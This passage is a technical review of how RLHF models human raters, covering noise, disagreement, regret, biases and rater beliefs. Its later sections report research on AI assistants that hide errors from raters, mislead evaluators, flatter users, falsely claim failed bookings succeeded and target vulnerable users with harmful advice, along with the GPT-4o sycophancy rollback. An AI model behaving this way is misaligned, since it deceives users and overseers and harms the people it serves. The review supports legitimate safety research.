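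Horter and colleagues cite earlier attempts to vary β with the type of feedback, the rater's expertise, or signs of difficulty such as the time a rater spent. These attempts all need outside evidence of reliability, because comparisons alone do not determine β.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

Raters also choose differently because they want different things, and a fixed β treats that as noise too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed and which biases affected them.

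Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of customers lose 0.1 units of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 1 unit. Mentioning the grant therefore adds an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 units per customer. But if all customers reliably pick the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grant out, and the reward model gives the answer that mentions it a relative score of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The same data could also come from customers who all dislike the information but make random mistakes when choosing.

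With two answers, the one most raters prefer gets the higher reward. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count if raters compare all pairs equally often. Borda count is a well-known voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, and its ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose three out of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though most raters prefer A and A would have come first without C in the data.

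Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three raters who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, A comes first after all.

Disagreement does not change the ranking of answers if raters' values are spread in the same way around each answer's average, as with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. Advice about the Pell Grant violates this condition because opinions about it depend heavily on income, while opinions about most other advice do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when the context is hidden, even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons is not always enough to show which answers have the higher average value.

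### What random errors reveal

Random errors can make this problem less severe, because people make more of them when they care less about the choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each rater a separate Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a β shared by all raters. Because the range of values is fixed, β has a concrete meaning: at β = 5, for example, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

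In the Pell Grant example with β = 5, high-income students choose against the grant only 62% of the time, because they lose so little by reading about it. Low-income students choose it 99% of the time. Overall, the comparisons split almost exactly in half. That is closer to the truth than 80 to 20, but the reward model still scores the two answers about equally even though one is clearly better on average.

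Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion, which is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves. They prove that if each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited raters. This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. The more decisively people choose, the less their choices reveal about how much they care.

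The proof uses a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and a majority who slightly prefer every other answer to the special one. Gölz and colleagues balance the two groups so that raters are equally likely to choose either answer in any comparison. At β = 5, a minority of about 2.5% can balance a majority that values the other answers at 0.01. The special answer is then worth 2.53 times as much on average as any other, but the comparison data don't distinguish it from the rest.

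RLHF and DPO can do worse than this bound. Without a KL penalty, their worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula. When training has to keep the policy close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the assistant almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the few between answers the assistant does give, so it may rank these answers wrongly.

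Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this by not using one reward for all raters. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, averaged over raters. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the value given by the formula above, so no method has a better worst case. NLHF would choose A in the example with five raters, but it would not help the low-income students if the other 80% reliably chose against the grant.

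### Detecting disagreement and serving groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement with distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible values. One version fits a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and sets the probability of preferring answer 1 to

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread indicates that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

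They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the pairs of answers, raters chose the more helpful and honest one, and for the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard a rater was using. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts when trained only on the helpfulness half, 3.7% when trained only on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% when trained on both.

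The distributional models detected the mixture of two standards without labels. In one version, observable features of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in value within the separate halves, but only 53% in the combined data. When another version used each answer's average value, it scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks, a worse result than the standard model's. Using the first percentile of each answer's range instead cut this to 13.4% without changing the model's accuracy at judging helpfulness. Such caution makes sense when some raters consider an answer dangerous, but it is harder to justify when a minority badly needs an answer that the majority finds mildly annoying.

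An assistant with information about its users can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to every group on a list the designer specifies in advance. The groups may overlap, which makes the problem difficult because a user in several groups still gets only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies and leave too little data for each. The paper's algorithm instead learns one policy that depends on group membership, using one comparison per user. The number of comparisons it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

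Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy can choose, the group's distortion approaches 1, the ideal. In the college example, the designer would have to list low-income students as a group, and the assistant would need information about who belongs to it. Four coffees are also far simpler to compare than an assistant's open-ended answers.

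### Judging outcomes or decisions

Raters sometimes compare stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot or two parts of a conversation. The designer then has to decide what a preference is about. Most work assumes that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable effects,

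regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V* is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position. The probability of preferring stretch 1 is then σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes on the way to a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters are indifferent. But the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent loses 2 points taking them and will lose 2 more walking back. Knox and colleagues also compare a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum because it hasn't crashed yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

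If luck affects the outcome, the regret model compares decisions by their expected results, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Preferences based on regret can therefore show whether a gamble is worth taking when preferences based on sums don't. Suppose a safe option pays 0 and a gamble is equally likely to pay −10 or a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Error-free raters who judge by sums will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Raters who judge by regret will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9.

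To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game in which a van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people after removing participants who had misunderstood the game. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, which means it assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made. The loss was 0.62 for summed reward (54%) and 0.69 for guessing (50%). The regret model also learned a near-optimal policy more often from small amounts of data, but both models did so with enough data.

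This is a modest advantage in one game. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is hard when they know little about the task.

Developers of chat assistants usually collect preferences between single replies. The sum of rewards is then the reward for one reply, and standard training maximises it as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call this an unexplained decision and show that the regret model makes it unnecessary. If raters judge by regret, the fitted score estimates the optimal advantage, which is how a reply compares with the best possible reply, taking the rest of the conversation into account. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then correct over many turns. *Influencing Humans to Conform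 to Preference Models for RLHF* also notes that the standard method for language models follows whether raters are assumed to judge by summed reward or by regret.

Suppose a rater prefers a clarifying question to an immediate guess. Under the summed-reward model, the question must be valuable in itself, but under the regret model, its value can come from the better answer it allows later, if the rater can foresee this.

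The two interpretations lead to the same training code for single replies, but not if a developer adds up the scores over several turns. No reply beats the best one, so a true advantage is never above 0 and adding up true advantages is safe. Fitted scores have an arbitrary zero point. This is harmless for single replies, but over a whole conversation it can reward or penalise the assistant for extra turns. Knox and colleagues studied this effect in 1,080 training runs on small grids. In 75 runs, adding up the scores performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the better method was correctly predicted by whether the learned scores encouraged or discouraged ending the task.

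### Writing known biases into the planner

A designer who knows how people go wrong can include the error in the human model. The bonus for a confident tone in the medicine example is a simple case. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this more generally by starting from the Bellman equation, which describes ideal planning:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

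The value of a situation s is the immediate reward plus the discounted future value that the best action yields, averaged over the situations s′ that might follow. Chan and colleagues represent different biases by changing different parts of this equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy rationality |
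| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes become more certain | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Good outcomes become more likely | Optimism |
| Reward r | Losses count more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Discount factor γ | A lower value | Short-sightedness |
| Number of steps planned | A short limit | Short-sightedness |

They simulated people with these biases and measured how well an observer who knew the bias could infer the reward. In 20 small random environments, every type of bias except loss aversion gave better results at some strength than perfect rationality did, once the observer had enough data. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

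Rational people with different goals often behave the same way. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so an observer could learn almost nothing from this about which of four possible rewards the driver had. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. An observer who knew that the driver planned only a few steps ahead could use this difference to infer how much they cared about speed.

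Noisy rationality has the same advantage. A rater who never errs reveals only which answer is better, but how often a noisy rater chooses each answer also shows how much better it is, as in the Pell Grant example. A known bias can help in a similar way. Suppose an otherwise error-free rater adds 1.2 points to any confident answer. If this rater chooses a hedged answer over a confident one, the hedged answer must be better by more than 1.2 points. But if the rater chooses the confident answer, an observer learns less than from an unbiased rater, because the hedged answer could still be better by up to 1.2 points. Whether the bias helps overall therefore depends on which answers raters compare.

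These benefits require the right model of how people choose. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisily rational can give worse results than ignoring their behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they never noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

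The model does not have to be exact, though. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. Confusing the two forms of short-sightedness also did little harm. But all the people in the study were simulated and had one bias each, while real raters have several at once, and nobody has a complete list of these biases.

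### Learning the planner from data

The obvious alternative is to let a neural network learn how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who attributes the lateness to impatience may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

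Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to a planner learned without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added some. Their first method trained the planner on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on other tasks. Their second method needed no known rewards. It started with a network that imitated optimal planning, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. For both methods, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks.

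They tested the methods on simulated people in grid worlds, using 8,000 examples of behaviour. Planning with the rewards inferred by the first method earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, compared with about 86% for the second. The same kind of network earned 79.7% if it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% if it assumed perfect rationality. Without the near-optimal starting point, the second method earned 2.6%. Learning the bias therefore required either some tasks with known rewards or a strong starting assumption that people are roughly competent.

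The network also caused errors. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, while both learning methods earned about 86%. But the exact algorithm earned only 8.7% when the people were noisily rational. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers needed something between a fixed list of biases and a fully learned planner. Their networks are now old, but designers would need extra assumptions with any network.

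### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues take a middle course. They keep the Bradley-Terry model, but ask a language model to judge whether a known cognitive bias influenced each choice. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. Each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter,

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

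where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to lower β and k sets how abruptly β falls. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)). In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, which makes β almost a switch. It is 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5.

Suppose that three raters choose a biased answer B and one chooses a sound answer A. With β = 1 throughout, the reward gap that best fits these choices is r_B − r_A = ln 3 = 1.10. Now suppose the judge gives β = 0.1 to each choice of B and β = 0.9 to the choice of A. The best-fitting gap g minimises

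−3 log σ(0.1g) − log σ(−0.9g),

and comes to about −1.68, so the sound answer gets the higher reward despite losing three to one.

At a gap of zero, each label pulls on the reward in proportion to its β, so β acts as the weight of a vote. The three labels for B have a total weight of 0.3 and the label for A has a weight of 0.9, so A wins. Lowering a single β shared by all comparisons would only widen B's lead, as it did in the medicine example. In that example, 70% of raters chose the wrong answer, so the correct answer wins if each wrong choice has less than 3/7 of the weight of each correct choice.

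The resulting formula no longer describes a rater consistently, because at the best-fitting gap it gives a 46% probability of choosing B and an 82% probability of choosing A, which add up to more than 100%. It is better understood as a way of discounting suspicious evidence. The judge determines the direction of the errors.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets of questions that tend to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to a choice between a biased answer and a correct or least biased one. They constructed the preference labels themselves, usually three for the biased answer and one for the other.

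On CogBias, they trained a reward model on these labels and used it to finetune Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before finetuning, but only 1.8% of the time after training with a fixed β of 1. Optimisation had turned a three-to-one majority into near unanimity, as in the medicine example. Other fixed or random values of β did equally badly. When the judge set β, the model was correct 67.6% of the time.

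| Biased labels per correct label | Correct with β = 1 | Correct with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% before finetuning to 60.0% with the judge. The CogBias training did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The judge has to assess the answer the rater chose, not just whether the question invites a bias. On BRU, a version that used only the question got 9.4% correct, about the same as a fixed β, while a version that used the chosen answer got 54.6%. This is because a β based only on the question is the same for both answers, so it cannot change which one wins. It also discards useful evidence from raters who avoided the bias.

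The method's success therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. For the 21 biases where it was more than 85% accurate, the finetuned model improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β version. For the four where it was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that correct judgements still shifted β more than incorrect ones did. But this test examined only the weights, and the results for individual biases suggest that a judge this weak would improve the model little.

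The BRU results are weaker evidence because the test set had only 21 questions. The judge's version got 49.2% correct, while versions with fixed values of β got 9% to 10%. It scored about eight points higher than the model before finetuning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model trained on BRU also improved on anchoring questions from CogBias, from 37.7% correct before training to 44.3%, which is some sign of transfer.

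No raters took part in either experiment, and every question had only two options and a known preferred answer. The researchers used these known answers to choose k and θ for CogBias and to correct the judge where it consistently confused the biased and unbiased answers. A developer could do the same for arithmetic or probability puzzles, but not for career advice or the tone of a letter. In those cases, the judge might misclassify an unusual preference as a bias, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. On BRU, the judge was 98% accurate at telling the biased answer from the sound one, so a developer could have used its verdicts as the training labels. The method is more useful when a judge can recognise a bias but raters have information that the judge lacks.

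## When raters are mistaken or can be misled

A judge that discounts biased choices cannot help if neither it nor the raters have access to what the assistant did. Assistants now search the web, edit files and run programs, and the people who rate them often see only a final message or a log. Standard RLHF treats their ratings as if they had seen everything. But raters can only approve of what they think happened, so the reward model learns to score how good the assistant's behavior looks to them.

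A belief model is a human model that includes what the rater thinks the assistant did. Researchers can use it to see what goes wrong when raters are mistaken and, in some cases, to correct for the mistake.

### Why looking good pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training optimises when raters see only part of what happened. They kept the assumption of noisy rationality but applied it to the raters' beliefs. Let s be everything that happened in one run of the assistant, G(s) its return (the total reward), and o(s) the part that the rater sees. The rater gives a probability B(s′ | o) to each run s′ that might explain an observation o. The return that the rater expects is then

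G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

and the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is σ(β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the believed return in place of the true one. If each run always produces the same observation, a standard reward model learns G_obs, and the assistant learns to maximise it.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a program that needs it. The attempt works half the time. Success gives a return of 11, and a failure that appears in the log gives −4. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure gives −5 because the user dislikes hidden failures more. Stopping after installing the driver gives 1.

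If the second program does not appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped or failed silently. A rater who considers these equally likely expects a return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return that raters believe |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
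| Tries the second program and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though the user would be better off seeing them. With these returns, training would favour showing them only if raters who see a silent log were more than 5/6 sure that a failure had been hidden.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, the log normally reports only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The assistant can prove its success with a long log, which the user would rather not read. Compared with doing nothing, a success is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, and a failure is worth −1. Each attempt again works half the time, so an attempt is worth 2 on average without the long log and 1.5 with it.

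Suppose raters who see a silent log think there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded. A quiet success then looks worth 0.5, and quiet attempts look worth −0.25 on average, so training favours the long log. If raters instead think the chance is 90%, doing nothing looks worth 4.5, so training favours it.

Lang and colleagues call the two problems deceptive inflation and overjustification. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's return, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

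average believed return = average true return + E⁺ − E⁻.

If training picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher for the one it picks. Raters overestimate that policy more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. "Deceptive" refers to the false beliefs a policy produces, whether or not the assistant intends them. The result also applies to DPO, which fits the same choices.

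If raters knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, they could estimate its average return without watching any runs, and the gap between true and believed return would disappear. Real raters are further from this ideal than the raters in the model by Lang and colleagues, who describe noisy rationality as an optimistic assumption. Their model also leaves out reports the assistant writes about its own work, which give it another way to influence what raters believe.

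### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes errors harder for people to notice. They trained one small open model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar answers and one to general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests on each problem, because people in a pilot study wrote only a few simple tests of their own. Passing these tests correlated more strongly with evaluators' judgements (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

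They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
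|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after it.

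Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, given for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Accuracy improved, evaluators' approval rose slightly or fell, and their acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the flawed reward. On the reading questions, this training rewarded correct choices but not good explanations, so evaluators often remained unsure. The comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

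However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The training code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. According to a language model that compared the full and shortened versions, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models did not receive the story at all. When the three researchers reran the original training, the model learned to choose a single option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

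They then fixed the version with the general reward model by using a newer model, giving both the new model and the reward model the full story, and having the new model reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original setup had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made a difference.

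The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but more informative about an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' problem, in which the reward model could not check any answer against the story. The assistant usually could not work out the right answer either, so it could increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively. The programming results have a milder version of the flaw, since the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. They also come from only ten evaluators, whose errors rose by an amount that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this study shows how large the effect is in practice.

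### When a few users are vulnerable

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the assistant, so it can learn only what persuades them on average, whereas users reveal more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, mostly played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political opinions. The assistant began as a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and was updated with KTO before new ratings were collected.

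In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers in some situations. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging self-destructive behaviour and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users vulnerable in the conversations about personal problems. These users gave good ratings to answers that supported harmful wishes, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to identify them from their background and give them harmful answers, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This still happened when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

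Averaging ratings over all users offers little protection here. If the assistant can tell two groups apart, treating one badly does not affect the ratings it gets from the other, so it earns the highest average by giving each group whatever that group rewards. A small group provides less training data, but the other 98% of users do not rate the answers its members receive. The same ability to adapt would help low-income students in the Pell Grant example, because their preferences reflect what they need.

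Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to training improved test scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant started steering users away from booking instead.

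These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward harmful answers. The results show that training can find such a group if it exists, but they don't show how common these users are or how they would rate a real assistant. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated feedback about risky actions was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

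### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

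The pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it had changed its mind, and it adjusted the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block future releases, even when the ratings look good.

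In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the rollback, OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the same share of them were vulnerable as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, that would be 10 million people. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

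The ratings used in training and those used to test the update both measured whether users liked an answer at the time. If agreeable answers mislead users about what is good for them, both sets of ratings will contain the same error.

### Modelling what raters believe

If a designer knows what raters believe, training can use the raters' choices to infer the true return G instead of the believed one. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation examples. Standard training never produced the best policy. Training with the correct belief model produced it in three of the four versions, although they attributed one of these successes to luck.

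In the remaining case, the assistant still learned to hide errors. The log of a successful installation was the same whether or not the assistant had been suppressing errors, so raters' choices could reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. Suppose raters consider the two equally likely. The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of 21 with errors suppressed and 1 with errors shown have the same average and lead to the same choices. An assistant trained on the second pair would hide errors, because hiding them appears to return 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8, compared with −1.5 for showing them.

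In general, the choices determine G only up to

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is any change in returns that averages to zero under the raters' beliefs, whatever they see. (The change must also be one that some reward function could produce.) More comparisons cannot remove this ambiguity, because they would all come out the same. A designer could let raters see whether errors had been suppressed, or assume that this makes no difference when the installation succeeds. When there is no ambiguity, the method tolerates some inaccuracy. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

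Specifying a probability for every possible run is unrealistic outside small examples. People are more likely to think in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct or a robot has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a designer who knew about this mistake could interpret the raters' praise as praise for grasping, which they thought they saw.

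They assume that the value of a run is a weighted sum of its features:

true return = Σ_f λ_f · R_f, believed return = Σ_f ε_f · R_f.

Here λ_f is how strongly feature f is present, ε_f is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and R_f is how much the rater values it. In the medicine example, 70% of raters chose the confident, wrong answer B, which implied a reward gap of 0.85. Suppose they thought B had a 90% chance of being correct and the hedged answer A only a 50% chance. If they value only correctness, then 0.4R = 0.85, so a correct answer is worth R = 2.1. Since A is actually correct and B is not, the same choices now imply that A should score 2.1 points higher, without assuming any bonus for tone.

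If raters might also value confidence for its own sake, the equation has two unknowns: 0.4R_correct + R_confident = 0.85. Correctness could be worth 2.1 and confidence 0, or correctness 0 and confidence 0.85. A designer can separate the two values with pairs that differ only in correctness and that raters can easily check. If 88% of raters choose the correct answer in those pairs, correctness is worth about 2, which leaves only 0.05 for confidence.

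Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity about returns. This holds, for example, when combinations of the beliefs that raters form can reproduce every combination of features that could occur. A complete model can still be inaccurate, because the 50% and 90% figures are assumptions about people that the choices between A and B cannot confirm. The method also assumes that raters' values are a weighted sum of known features.

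Nobody has a full list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré relax the second assumption. One belief model covers another if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the other allows. A complete model that covers the true one can replace it for inferring returns. It may use different features, as long as a linear translation turns them into the rater's features, both for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. A model with more features is more likely to cover the true one, but it usually needs more varied feedback to be complete.

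Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, since researchers can already translate some of these representations linearly into concepts people understand. They have not tested the proposal, which would require an AI model that represents people's mistaken beliefs as well as the facts and has features rich enough to express the concepts raters use.

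### Showing raters what happened next

Another approach is to give raters better information, so that the designer needs to assume less about their beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, note that someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out. The assistant can influence this prediction, so training rewards it for making people too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the user does and what happens as a result. The rater sees this outcome before giving feedback.

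A separate model of the world determines the outcome, regardless of what the assistant claims. If an assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated user may buy it but will then discover the truth. The assistant can still influence what the user buys, but it cannot improve the outcome of a purchase by describing the product more favourably.

Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and university courses. For each request, the assistant saw the prices and features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. They scored true utility as 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice did not meet the user's requirement. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so someone who paid £500 when the cheapest suitable option cost £400 would score 0.8.

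A larger language model simulated both the user and the world, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. Training on immediate feedback increased the simulated users' satisfaction but lowered their true utility. In the shopping task, utility eventually became negative, so users would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback increased both satisfaction and utility.

Two hundred people then tested the shopping assistants by asking about products, deciding whether to buy one, and rating the service. After that, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement they had been given, and everyone rated the service again.

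| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer the more useful assistant. Training on hindsight feedback also helped outside shopping. On hallucination tests, which check for invented facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

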